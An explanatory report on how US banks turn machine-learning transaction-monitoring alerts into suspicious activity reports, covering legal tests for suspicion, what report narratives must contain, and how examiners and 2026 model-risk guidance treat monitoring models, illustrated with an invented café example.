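# Explaining machine-learning alerts and suspicious activity decisions in banks

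## How does a payment become a suspicious activity report?

Money laundering is concealing the illegal origin of money. Much of that money passes through banks, and most countries require banks to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. An American bank files a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN is the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), a government body that receives and analyses such reports. Banks and other American businesses filed 4.8 million SARs in twelve months, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), up from 4.3 million three years earlier.

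Staff cannot read every payment, so software selects the ones to review. Traditionally this software applied fixed rules, but a growing number of banks now add machine learning models, which derive their own criteria from past data. The change matters because a bank has to give reasons for what it does with the results. When a rule flags an account, the reason is clear, for example that the account took in more cash than the rule allows, but a model combines many facts about a customer into a single score without giving a reason for it.

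In an invented example, a café has a 70-day-old account at an American bank and declared cash takings of $20,000 a month. In 30 days the account receives 14 cash deposits of $8,900 to $9,800, totaling $131,000, which is more than six times the declared monthly amount. The café wires out $126,000, or 96% of the cash, within 48 hours of the deposits. Every deposit is also just under $10,000, the amount above which an American bank must file a separate, routine report on cash. Splitting cash to stay under that threshold is called structuring. Structuring and passing money quickly through an account are two of the best-known typologies, or known patterns of laundering. This activity doesn't prove a crime, because the café may have been paid in cash for a large catering job and may have wired the money to suppliers.

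### Monitoring and the alert

The café's deposits and wires go through as normal. *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, from the Dutch Banking Association, explains that banks do this kind of monitoring after the transaction, so the software is used to select who gets a second look. Suspicion may also arise because a teller notices the deposits or the police ask about the owner. The manual that US bank examiners use to inspect a bank's controls covers all these routes. Its chapter on suspicious activity is *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the FFIEC, the council through which American bank regulators agree common standards. BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act, the 1970 law on which the whole system is based. At large banks, though, automated systems do much of the monitoring. These systems produce alerts, which signal that a customer or payment needs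 review.

The oldest way to raise an alert is a rule scenario, a fixed condition such as several cash deposits just under a threshold. The manual's examples include cash transactions of $7,000 to $10,000, and small cash amounts that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. The café would trigger the first. Rule scenarios are easy to read and to tie to a typology, but each tends to cover one kind of behaviour, and a badly chosen threshold can miss the activity it is meant to catch. FFIEC describes a bank whose structuring filter reacts only to more than $10,000 of cash in a day, a limit that someone structuring deposits takes care not to exceed. Banks therefore run many scenarios. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, followed one European bank for two years and found between 70 and 100 of them.

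Supervised models learn from past decisions. The bank's developers first turn each customer's behaviour into numbers, called features, such as the total cash deposited last month or the share of incoming money that leaves within two days. They then label each past example, for instance by whether the bank filed a SAR. A training procedure adjusts the model until its scores separate the examples with a report from those without, and the bank applies the finished model to new activity. The bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied used a random forest, which pools the results of many small decision trees. Such models are useful because they pick up combinations of features. Heavy cash deposits are common among cafés and quick wires among importers, but a new account with both may resemble accounts that investigators reported before. A bank can use the score to sort the alerts that its rules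 raise or to create alerts directly.

Unsupervised models learn without labels, either by grouping customers who behave alike or by measuring how far an account lies from its peers. Such a model might flag the café because other small restaurants deposit less cash and keep their money in the account for longer. It could do so even if the bank had never seen structuring before, which is the main reason to run one. But unusual behaviour is often innocent. An inheritance or the sale of a house makes an account look strange for a month. The Dutch Banking Association accepts that unsupervised models generally produce more false alerts than supervised ones.

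People make decisions at this stage too, but they make them before the café's first deposit. Managers choose the scenarios and thresholds, developers choose the features and labels, and validators test the result. The documents they write during this work are the first record in the chain. The second is the alert itself, stored with the scenario that raised it or the score the model gave it.

### Review and disposition

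The alert then goes to an investigator, the bank employee who reviews it. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the investigator decides whether the activity has an innocent explanation, the account needs further monitoring, or the alert should become a case for deeper investigation. The review ends with a disposition, the decision to close the alert or escalate it towards a report.

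For the café, the investigator would compare the deposits with the declared takings, look up the owners, trace where the wires went and search the news. Some of this information is not in the model's data. One investigator told Gerlings and Constantiou that manual review gives a broader picture of the customer, including where the person lives and which shops they use. Investigators at that bank left a written comment with the outcome when they closed an alert, whereas alerts closed by the model had a score.

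How much American banks must document at this point is less settled than it was. The manual tells investigators to document their conclusions and banks to document the specific reason for filing or not filing. In October 2025 the regulators published answers to frequently asked questions. The fourth answer, quoted in *New SAR guidance* by the accounting and consulting firm Wipfli, states that banks are neither required nor expected to document a decision not to file. Wipfli points out that many public enforcement actions had demanded such documentation. The online manual now directs examiners to the newer answers but still includes the older text below them.

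If the investigator escalates, a more senior team takes over and may combine several alerts into one case. A person or committee then uses the team's findings to make the final decision. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank has to decide whether the activity meets the legal test for suspicion. It does not have to show that the café's owner committed a crime, because investigating crime is the job of the police. Under the October 2025 answers, the bank needs at least a reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid the cash report, so closeness to the $10,000 line is not enough by itself, according to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025).

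### The report

The bank has 30 days to file a report after a review gives it reason to consider the activity suspicious, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect. Because this period starts with the review's finding rather than the software's alert, an alert can wait in a queue without breaching the deadline, though regulators expect the bank to complete the review within a reasonable time.

The SAR has fields for names, accounts and amounts, boxes for the type of activity, and a narrative explaining what happened and why it is suspicious. The bank may attach a spreadsheet of transactions but may not use it to replace the narrative. It must keep a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years, and nobody at the bank may tell the café about the report. If the deposits continue, the bank can review the account after 90 days and file again by day 120.

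Most of the work goes into alerts that never lead to a report. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 15 members with at least $100 billion in assets and estimated that they spend 21.41 staff hours for each SAR filed. FinCEN's estimate was 1.98 hours. The banks have an interest in a high number, but much of the gap comes from what each side counts. The Bank Policy Institute included all the hours that staff spent on alerts, whether or not a report followed. According to the software vendor Verafin (2020), FinCEN divided the process into six stages in 2020 but left running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts and turning alerts into cases out of its estimate because it lacked data on these first three stages.

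The usual estimate is that fewer than one in twenty alerts proves justified. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) repeats this figure, but it is an industry estimate for rule-based monitoring, and no regulator publishes a count. A rate that low could arise if few accounts are suspicious. One model tested in the paper flags 60% of suspicious accounts and 15% of innocent ones. On the paper's synthetic data, where one account in five is suspicious, half of the model's alerts are correct. If one account in a hundred were suspicious, about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

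Systems with a narrower task can have a much higher yield, the share of reviewed alerts that investigators confirm. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system that looks only for money mules, people who let others pass criminal money through their accounts. In one month of use, the new model had a yield of 89% on 302 alerts, against 61% on 211 monthly alerts from the bank's five rule-based reports. A single month with three investigators is thin evidence about machine learning in general, but it does show that even rules can have a yield well above one alert in twenty.

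### Who reads the reasons

Three kinds of reader want reasons from this process, and they want them for different purposes.

An investigator who knows that the café's alert came from fast outgoing wires can start by looking at the recipients, but a score of 97 alone doesn't show where to look. Staff at the bank in Gerlings and Constantiou's study worried about colleagues "scratching their heads" over high scores, and one investigator admitted that a high-priority mark affected how they would treat an alert.

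Examiners want to know whether the bank's controls work. They read policies, check how the bank set its thresholds, and test a sample of individual decisions. The FFIEC also has them check that the bank does not limit alerts merely to fit its staffing. If they review the café's file at all, they do so months later, without having seen the evidence at the time. Internal auditors review files in much the same way. At the European bank, auditors and regulators sampled clients and could ask about anything from the overall process to the outcome of a single alert.

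The FIU and the police behind it want to know about the café and have little use for details of the bank's model. Across the United States, 464 agencies can search the reports through FinCEN's tool. Some federal agencies have also built the data into their own systems, which account for 61 million of the year's 64 million searches. A detective may find the café's SAR years later by searching for the name of someone who received a wire, but only if the bank included that name in the report. Others read the reports to find new cases. Criminal investigators from the IRS, the American tax agency, sit on review teams that meet regularly in 94 federal court districts to pick out reports worth pursuing. According to FinCEN, about a tenth of the investigations those investigators opened in fiscal 2025 began with a SAR.

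### Why the labels are poor

Banks find out very little of what the police learn. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use SARs or what difference SARs make. FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks comprehensively which of their SARs were useful. It began giving feedback to individual institutions in 2017, but GAO found that it did not do so regularly. The IRS started a feedback programme in March 2025. General feedback may help a bank write better reports, but to label those reports for training a model, the bank needs to know the outcome of each one.

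Even the basic numbers are old. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to FinCEN that 4% of SARs lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a figure that came from a 2018 survey of banks. The committee's chairman used it to argue that most reports have little value. It doesn't show that, because an agency can read and use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. It does show how rarely banks hear from law enforcement about the reports they file.

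Banks train supervised models on their own past decisions about whether to escalate an alert, file a report, or close a customer's account. The Dutch Banking Association says there is "no gold standard" among these decisions, and that a later step in the process does not necessarily give a more accurate label than an earlier one. The labels are also incomplete, because investigators mostly see accounts that a rule or model has flagged. A launderer whom every rule and model missed appears in the training data as an ordinary customer. Banks can review a sample of accounts that raised no alert, but these samples are small and investigators often review them more quickly.

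Gerlings and Constantiou reasonably defend such labels. A bank has a duty to report suspicion and need not know how the case ended, so it makes sense to predict past decisions to report. But a high score for the café means only that it resembles accounts that this bank's staff found suspicious. If the staff were too hard on cash-heavy businesses for ten years, the model will score those businesses too high, and even a perfectly accurate explanation of its reasoning will repeat the staff's mistake.

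### Four things to explain

In the café's case, a request to "explain the alert" could mean any of four things. They are easy to confuse because the same few facts appear in all of them.

| What needs explaining | The question about the café | Who mainly asks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Which patterns does it catch, and would it miss a café that spread its cash over three accounts? | Examiners, the bank's own validators |
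| One alert | Why did this account score high this month? | The investigator |
| One disposition | Why did the investigator escalate, or accept the catering job as an explanation? | Auditors, examiners, later investigators |
| One report | What did the café do, and why does the bank find it suspicious? | The FIU and the police |

A correct answer to one of these questions can be useless for the next. Suppose the model gave the café a high score mainly because the account was new. That may correctly explain the score, but it is a poor reason to report anyone, and a SAR based on it would give the police no useful information. The investigator who follows up the alert might still find the 14 deposits and the rapid wires, and the bank might then file an excellent report without mentioning the model. Or the investigator might find catering invoices for the full $131,000 and close the alert. The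 explanation of the high score would still be accurate, even though the café had done nothing wrong.

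## What reasons must the report give?

An American bank must report the café once it has enough suspicion, and the report must explain that suspicion. A federal regulation sets the threshold for suspicion, which a bank can meet with fairly little evidence. The requirement to explain comes mostly from FinCEN's instructions and guidance, and a bank cannot meet it with only a model score.

### The test for filing

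The test stands in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must file when one or more transactions come to at least $5,000 and it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- The money comes from illegal activity, or the customer is trying to hide its source or ownership in order to get around federal law.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade a requirement of the BSA, such as the routine report on cash above $10,000.
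- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts".

Knowing and suspecting are states of mind, but "reason to suspect" is an objective standard. It applies even if a bank's staff suspected nothing, as long as the facts in front of them would have made a reasonable banker suspicious.

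The last ground is the broadest and the closest to machine learning, since a model can measure how far a transaction is out of character. But the bank must also look at the transaction's background and possible purpose and find no reasonable explanation. It would consider the café's catering invoices at this step. AUSTRAC's *Suspicious Matter Reporting* (2025), a guide from the Australian FIU, makes the same distinction. Because customers sometimes have irregular patterns, it advises that a business should make further checks before deciding that unusual behaviour is suspicious.

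Whether cash transactions count as structuring depends on the customer's purpose. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other regulators stated in the first answer of *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that a bank does not have to report cash transactions at or near $10,000 if it has no information that the customer designed them to avoid the cash report. Structuring means dealing in cash, in any amount and on one or more days, "for the purpose of evading" that report. A customer can therefore be structuring with deposits of $4,000, while a shop might deposit $9,800 fourteen times without structuring because its insurer covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises.

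The regulators added that their answers change no legal requirement, and a footnote allows banks to use suitably tailored automated monitoring. A monitoring rule for cash transactions just under $10,000 can keep raising alerts. An alert alone does not oblige the bank to report, but the bank may file voluntarily. In April 2026 FinCEN copied the answer into its filing instructions and added that banks must keep appropriate records "in each case". That is hard to reconcile with the fourth October answer, under which a bank need not document a decision not to file.

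The size of the café's 14 deposits would not by itself require a report. But the bank also knows how far the cash exceeded the café's declared takings and how quickly it left the account. These facts help the bank judge whether the money is criminal and whether the activity is out of character, and neither judgment depends on the $10,000 threshold.

### What the narrative must contain

The regulation requires banks to complete a SAR but leaves the content of the narrative to FinCEN. Under FinCEN's current filing instructions (2026), the bank must describe the activity clearly, completely and concisely, including what was unusual or irregular about it. Banks still base their narratives on a fuller guide from FinCEN (2003), and FFIEC repeats the guide's main points in Appendix L of the examination manual. The guide and the appendix are organized around the same six questions.

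| Question | What the bank should write |
|---|---|
| Who? | The suspects' occupations, addresses and identification numbers, and how they relate to one another |
| What? | The instruments, such as cash, wires or shell companies, and the source and destination of the money |
| When? | The date the bank first noticed the activity, its duration, and individual dates and amounts as well as the total |
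| Where? | The branches, and any foreign country or bank |
| Why? | What makes the activity unusual for this customer, compared with similar customers |
| How? | The method, for example cash deposits under $10,000 followed by wires, with the details of both |

FinCEN suggests an introduction that names the suspected violation, a body that gives the facts in chronological order, and a conclusion that covers what the bank did next, such as closing the account.

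Its examples, most of them real reports with the names removed, are more instructive than its headings. One that FinCEN judged sufficient resembles the café's case. A used-car lot with fewer than ten cars deposited $9,800 in cash six times between June 3 and June 12, 2003. Two people took turns making the deposits at two branches, and a $9,800 check moved the money to another bank the day after each deposit. The reporting bank listed every date and amount, named the person who made each deposit, and noted that the account had shown no similar activity since it opened.

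Another bank's entire narrative was "We believe this customer is structuring to avoid CTR filing." (A CTR, or currency transaction report, is the routine report on cash.) FinCEN found nothing useful in it. The bank may well have been right, but it gave no facts from which a reader could reach the same conclusion. A third bank worked through the form's checklist from A to L, writing "N.A." where it had no answer, but never gave the dates or amounts of the four transactions it was reporting.

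Four years later, in 2007, FinCEN was still finding such reports. Its *Suggestions for Addressing Common Errors Noted in Suspicious Activity Reporting* draws mainly on reports from money transfer and similar businesses. Some filers left the narrative blank. Others repeated what was already in the form's fields, as in "Wired $2,000 to Mexico." Some ticked the box for structuring but gave no facts to support it. FinCEN pointed out that when the narrative is blank, the fields can still supply the who, what, when and where, so the reader loses the explanation of why the activity was suspicious.

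Two of the current instructions are especially relevant to reports that begin with an alert. The bank should record any explanation the customer gave, including when and to whom. It should describe its own policies and practices only if the reader needs them to understand the activity. Using a monitoring model is one of those practices, so the bank will normally leave the model's scores out of the report.

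### How the authorities use the reasons

Some of these demands arose from the technology of 2003, when staff at an IRS computing center in Detroit typed the reports into a database. They typed the narrative text but not tables or attachments, so if a bank wrote "see attached", a detective got no information. Today the bank can attach a spreadsheet of transactions, but it keeps all other supporting documents, including invoices, account-opening papers and any chart of the reasons for a model's alert, and the authorities have to ask for them.

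Specific details also help detectives find a report in a search. FinCEN asks banks to put certain key terms from its advisories into their narratives, which makes reports about one scheme easier to gather. FINTRAC, the Canadian FIU, has identified networks of suspected launderers through details as small as nicknames, email addresses and phone numbers. A report that gave only a score of 0.85 would not help detectives link the café to anyone else.

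The police also need facts for their next step. FINTRAC's guidance for banks describes three levels of suspicion. The lowest, a hunch, does not justify a report. The level for a report, "reasonable grounds to suspect", requires facts, context and recognized warning signs that make laundering possible, but the bank does not have to verify them. "Reasonable grounds to believe" requires verified facts that make laundering probable. Canadian police must reach that level before they can get a court order for records, so a report gives them a start only if it contains something they can verify.

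### Articulable facts

American law calls reasons of this kind "articulable facts", meaning facts that a person can put into words. The phrase comes from *Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision on police stops, which Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule* reprints in edited form. Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, watched two men take turns walking past a store window, looking in and returning to confer, five or six times each. He suspected they were planning a robbery. After a third man joined them, McFadden stopped the group, patted them down and found two revolvers.

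The Court upheld the search by eight votes to one. It held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" which, together with rational inferences from them, justify the intrusion. The requirement exists so that a judge can later check the officer's decision against an objective standard, namely whether those facts would have persuaded a reasonably cautious person that the intrusion was justified.

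The phrase does not appear in the SAR regulation for banks, the October 2025 answers or Appendix L. Under the regulation, the filing deadline runs from when the bank detects "facts that may constitute a basis for filing", but the regulation does not specify how well the bank must be able to express them. FINTRAC's wording is closest to that of *Terry*. A Canadian bank must be able to "demonstrate and articulate" its suspicion so that someone with similar training would probably reach the same conclusion from the same information.

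Much of the reasoning in *Terry* also applies to banks. Each of the café's deposits may be innocent, like each walk past the window, but together they may justify suspicion. The Court gave weight to what an officer infers from experience, and bank investigators rely on experience too. A detective who reads a SAR, much like the judge, has to assess a decision without having seen the evidence at the time.

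*Terry* restrains the state, and an officer who acts on too few facts may lose the evidence in court. A bank, however, mainly risks penalties for reporting too little. Federal law protects it from civil liability for the reports it files, even voluntary ones, and the customer, who is not supposed to learn of the report, has little chance to contest its reasons. An examiner may criticize a thin narrative, but there is no hearing like the one where Terry tried to have the revolvers excluded. So although the readers of a SAR need "articulable facts," the phrase poorly describes what American law requires before a bank may file one.

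### The English test for suspicion

English law distinguishes suspicion from the grounds for it even more sharply. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Da Silva* (2006). Hilda Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars and claimed wages for people who did no work there. The money went into her bank accounts, and a jury convicted her of helping him keep it while suspecting that he had committed a crime. The trial judge had told the jury that any "inkling or fleeting thought" would be enough to count as suspicion.

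The Court of Appeal thought those words liable to mislead, though it upheld the conviction. It held that to suspect something, a person must think there is a possibility, "more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be clear, aimed at specific facts or based on reasonable grounds. Da Silva's lawyer had asked the court to read "reasonable grounds" into the law. The judges refused because Parliament had used that phrase in a neighboring section and left it out of this one.

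However, a bank cannot rely on *Da Silva* alone. The Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, which replaced the law in that case, makes it an offense for staff at banks and other regulated firms to fail to report. As the court noted, that part of the Act covers both people who suspect and people who have "reasonable grounds for suspecting". An English banker must therefore report a real suspicion even if its grounds are weak, and may also commit an offense by missing what the facts plainly suggested. The American wording has much the same effect.

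In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), the Court of Appeal came close to deciding whether a computer's output can be a suspicion. Jayesh Shah claimed losses of about $331 million after HSBC delayed several transfers, the largest worth $28.8 million, while it reported him and waited for official consent. One of his arguments was that a suspicion generated automatically by a computer program would belong to no person and so fall outside the statute. Lord Justice Longmore called the position "less clear in theory" but found it almost impossible to imagine a report with no human input. In any case, HSBC's solicitor had given evidence that at least three employees suspected each transaction.

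Shah could still insist on a trial, because the bank had to prove its suspicion. According to Mondaq's *High Court addresses a bank's obligations towards its customers*, the trial court accepted that a compliance officer who exercised independent judgment could hold the suspicion on the bank's behalf. The courts did not have to decide what would follow if there were no such person. That question is more likely to arise now than in 2010, because software can draft a whole report.

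### Can a score count as a fact?

FINTRAC defines a fact, for reporting purposes, as something that exists or has happened, and adds that it "cannot be an opinion". The model gave the café a score of 0.85, which is a fact about the bank's software. As a statement about the café, the score is much closer to an opinion, because it is an inference from the deposits, the wires and the age of the account. In the terms of *Terry*, the score belongs with the rational inferences, which must be based on facts.

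A score also adds little to a narrative that already has the facts. The model computed it from the same deposits and wires, so a reader who takes it for independent evidence may count them twice. The detective can't interpret a score of 0.85 without knowing whether it is a probability and how many of the bank's customers score higher, and another bank's 0.85 may mean something different. If the model learned from the bank's past reports, citing its score as the reason for another report is circular.

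There is also a serious argument that an alert from a model with a good record is itself a reason to suspect. The Court gave weight to McFadden's experience without asking him to list the incidents that had taught him what a planned robbery looks like. A model's training is a kind of experience too, and the bank can measure how well the model works. The money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, for example, had an 89% yield. Such a record is specific, an auditor could verify it, and it should raise a reasonable person's estimate of the chance that the next flagged account is a mule's. A bank that ignored such an alert would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to suspect. Under *Da Silva*, an employee who trusts the model, and therefore thinks laundering is a real possibility, already suspects it.

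This argument is convincing about when suspicion begins. A score from a well-tested model justifies an investigation, and in some legal systems it might be enough to create the duty to report. But the score does not help with the content of the report, because a hit rate describes a group of accounts and the police want to know what this café did. Even if the hit rate were perfect, the police could not use it to decide whom to question or which records to request.

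FIU guidance outside the United States is consistent with this division. FINTRAC calls human review of automatically detected transactions a "best practice" rather than a requirement, but it expects the bank to explain its grounds in every report. In Australia, AUSTRAC includes alerts in the material a business should review before deciding separately whether it has reasonable grounds. The business must then explain in the report what made it suspicious, according to AUSTRAC's *Suspicious Matter Reporting SMR FAQ* (2025).

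### The café's report, written twice

Suppose the investigator finds no catering invoices and the bank decides to file. Someone in a hurry might write this:

> Our transaction monitoring model gave this account a score of 0.85 on May 11, 2026, above our alert threshold of 0.70. The main factors were cash intensity, outflow velocity and account age. We consider the activity suspicious.

The report doesn't name the company that received the wires, so a search for that company won't find it. The only date in the narrative is the date of the alert. "Cash intensity" and "outflow velocity" are names of model features, the kind of in-house jargon that FINTRAC tells banks to avoid. They indicate the kinds of facts the model weighed but not the facts themselves. For a detective, this report is hardly more useful than the one-line report about structuring that FinCEN rejected in 2003.

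A second version, with invented names and details, might read:

> We are reporting Corner Café LLC and its owner, Jane Doe, for cash deposits and wires that do not fit the business. Ms. Doe opened account 1234567 at our Main Street branch in Anytown, Ohio, on March 2, 2026, and told us to expect $20,000 a month in cash. Between April 13 and May 8, she made 14 cash deposits of $8,900 to $9,800, each on a different day, at our Main Street and Station Road branches, for a total of $131,000. Over the same period she wired $126,000 to Oakline Trading, account 7654321 at XYZ Bank in Lisbon, Portugal, always within 48 hours of a deposit. For example, she deposited $9,800 on April 13 and $9,600 on April 14, and wired $18,700 on April 15. The attached file lists every transaction. On May 6 Ms. Doe told the Main Street manager that the cash came from a catering job, but she did not name the client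 or provide an invoice. Three cafés of similar size that use the same branch each deposit less than $25,000 in cash a month. We found no public information about what Oakline Trading sells, and we know of no reasonable explanation for this activity. We continue to monitor the account. Our file number is 26-0417.

This version includes all three of the model's factors, but as amounts and dates. Police who don't know that the bank has a model could still ask the Portuguese authorities about Oakline Trading, interview the tellers at both branches, or look for other reports that name the same company.

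The bank also avoids accusing Ms. Doe of structuring. It gives the size and timing of the deposits, which may suggest structuring to a reader, but it bases its suspicion on their mismatch with the business and the lack of an explanation. That is the safer course under the October 2025 answer, because the file contains no direct evidence of her purpose. An accusation would have more support if a teller had seen her take back $600 after hearing about the cash report. FinCEN's 2003 examples include a similar case, in which two men each tried to buy $3,500 in money orders and cut their purchases to below $3,000 when the clerks asked for identification.

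The second report could still be wrong about the café. If the catering job was real, the client's name and an invoice would probably prove it, and the police would know from the narrative to ask for them.

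## What do examiners ask of the model and of closed alerts?

Unlike the police, a bank examiner needs to know how the bank's model scored the café, because a flaw in the model could cause the bank to miss dozens of other suspicious accounts. The examiner may also review alerts that the bank closed without a report, which the police normally never see.

Examiners' questions about how a bank explains a model's scores come from guidance, which regulators rewrote in April 2026, and from examiners' usual practice. Neither the SAR regulation nor the federal rule on anti-money-laundering programs requires a bank to explain those scores.

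### Law, guidance and habit

The law requires every American bank to run an anti-money-laundering program. In the preamble to a proposed new program rule, FinCEN (2026) lists the four traditional parts: internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer and staff training. A fifth part, checks on who customers are and what they do, came later. A monitoring model is one of the internal controls, so the independent tester has to cover it. But the list doesn't require the bank to explain individual scores, such as why one café scored 0.85.

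Guidance describes what regulators consider good practice. It does not bind banks, but it can come to feel binding. In October 2000, FinCEN suggested, as a rule of thumb, that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to read this as a duty to review the customer again after every report. FinCEN and the bank regulators first stated in October 2025 that no such duty exists.

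Habit is the least visible of the three, because it consists of whatever examiners request when they visit a bank.

| | Main texts | What it means for a monitoring model | If the bank falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The BSA, the program rule and the SAR regulation | The controls must work, and someone independent must test them | Penalties or an enforcement order |
| Guidance | The model risk guidance of April 2026 | Validation, which may include a look at what drives the scores | No criticism for departing from the guidance alone |
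| Habit | The FFIEC manual and examiners' lists of questions | Questions about where the bank uses AI, how it set its thresholds and why it closed particular alerts | Criticism, if the examiner can tie the problem to a law or an unsafe practice |

### The guidance of 2011 and 2021

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on model risk. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Bankers know the guidance as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. New capital rules had led banks to rely on more models, and the guidance covered nearly all of them.

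A bank was supposed to show that each model was conceptually sound, meaning that its design and assumptions suited its purpose. The bank was also supposed to test the results and submit the model to "effective challenge", a critical review by experts with enough independence and standing to get a bad model changed.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, lists several demanding details in the old text. Banks were to review or validate every model at least once a year, and boards or their delegates were to approve the bank's policies on models just as often. The agencies also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. All this was formally nonbinding, but the agencies did not say so in the text and wrote of "supervisory expectations", so a bank could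 not be sure what would happen if it departed from the guidance.

In April 2021 the regulators published a statement on how the guidance applied to BSA compliance systems. Whether such a system counted as a model depended on the bank, but a simple tool that flagged transactions on a single factor did not. A bank could therefore have argued that the rule that catches the café's cash deposits was not a model, though it could hardly have argued the same about a random forest. The statement also described the 2011 guidance as nonbinding and largely repeated the earlier demands about purchased models. The bank was to get evidence from the vendor of how it had developed the model, validate the model independently, and have a plan in case the vendor failed.

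On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced both texts with a single, less detailed document, so SR 11-7 is no longer the current standard for monitoring models. The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the booklet on models from the agency's handbook for examiners.

### One sentence on explanation

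The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) mentions explaining complex models only once, under conceptual soundness. The agencies write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important in some cases, while in others different assessments may be more practical, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

The agencies do not define "interpretability measures", which presumably covers any method that shows which inputs drive a model's outputs. A random forest contains no theory of money laundering that a validator could evaluate, so a monitoring model looks like the kind of case they had in mind.

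However, a bank can choose benchmarking instead, and the two methods find different faults. Suppose the developers gave the model a feature for whether the bank had restricted the account. Staff mostly restrict accounts they already suspect, so the feature reflects the suspicion the model is supposed to predict. The model would look excellent on past data but perform much worse on a new account like the café's, which nobody has restricted yet. A validator who checks which features drive the scores will probably spot this within an hour, but one who compares the model's accuracy with that of a second model trained on the same features may see two excellent results and approve both.

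The passage also concerns the model as a whole. A validator could satisfy it by ranking features across a year of alerts, without showing investigators the reason for any individual alert.

The agencies also recommend outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's outputs with what actually happened. A bank can do this well for loans because it eventually learns who repaid. For a monitoring model, it mostly has only its own investigators' decisions to compare with, and agreement may just show that the model imitates the staff. Examining what drives the scores is therefore more useful in monitoring than in lending, though the agencies do not draw that conclusion.

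Examiners treat models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than others. They also count complexity as a source of risk, and want the most thorough oversight for the most material models. A bank would therefore find it hard to class its main monitoring model as immaterial.

The agencies now ask less of banks that use purchased models. They accept that a vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret. The bank should still develop an understanding of the model's design, development data and performance, and monitor whether the model stays accurate. Sullivan & Cromwell note that the agencies no longer explicitly ask for a contingency plan. The agencies leave each bank to work out how well it can understand a model whose method it has never seen.

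### Which systems and banks the guidance covers

The agencies now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theories. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind their design or use. A scenario that flags cash transactions of $7,000 to $10,000 is outside the definition if someone picked those limits without statistical analysis. If the bank's statisticians derived the limits from past alerts, it is less clear whether the scenario is a model, because its design used statistics.

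The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking. Sullivan & Cromwell suggest that the threshold comes from the OCC, which classes banks below $30 billion as community banks. The threshold makes sense for model risk in general, since small banks use fewer models. It is less suitable for monitoring, because a small bank is more likely to buy its monitoring software than to build it, and less likely to employ anyone who could question the vendor about how it works.

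The guidance has little force even above that line. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

A hypothetical case shows how the two statements apply together. A bank never validates its model. After a software update, the model stops reading wire transfers, nobody notices for eight months, and the bank fails to report 40 customers. The examiner can't criticize the bank just for skipping a step in the guidance. But the 40 missing reports may violate the SAR regulation, and leaving a control unchecked for eight months may violate the program rule. If the unvalidated model had kept working, the examiner would have much less basis for criticizing the bank.

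Sullivan & Cromwell think the change gives banks more confidence to depart from the guidance when they have a sound risk-based reason. They still advise banks to keep protections proportionate to their risks.

### Generative and agentic AI

The guidance does not cover generative AI, which writes text, or agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to govern them through their general risk management. They also planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but none appears to have come out by early December 2026.

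The OCC did not wait for it and issued a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on November 4, 2026. The title uses the government's new term for artificial intelligence, which an executive order introduced that fall and which also covers what the technology may become. The OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that the framework is mainly for generative and agentic models, and that the April guidance still applies to other models.

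Explanation has a somewhat larger place in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary. It lists explainability among the factors a bank may weigh when deciding how risky a use of AI is, along with the consequences of a wrong decision, whether someone can reverse it, and how far the system acts alone. The OCC also warns that complex, opaque systems may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the rules, while the bank's legal duties stay the same.

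A system's risk depends more on its consequences than on its sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By that reasoning, software that closes the café's alert on its own would need tighter control than software that drafts a narrative for an investigator to approve. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in.

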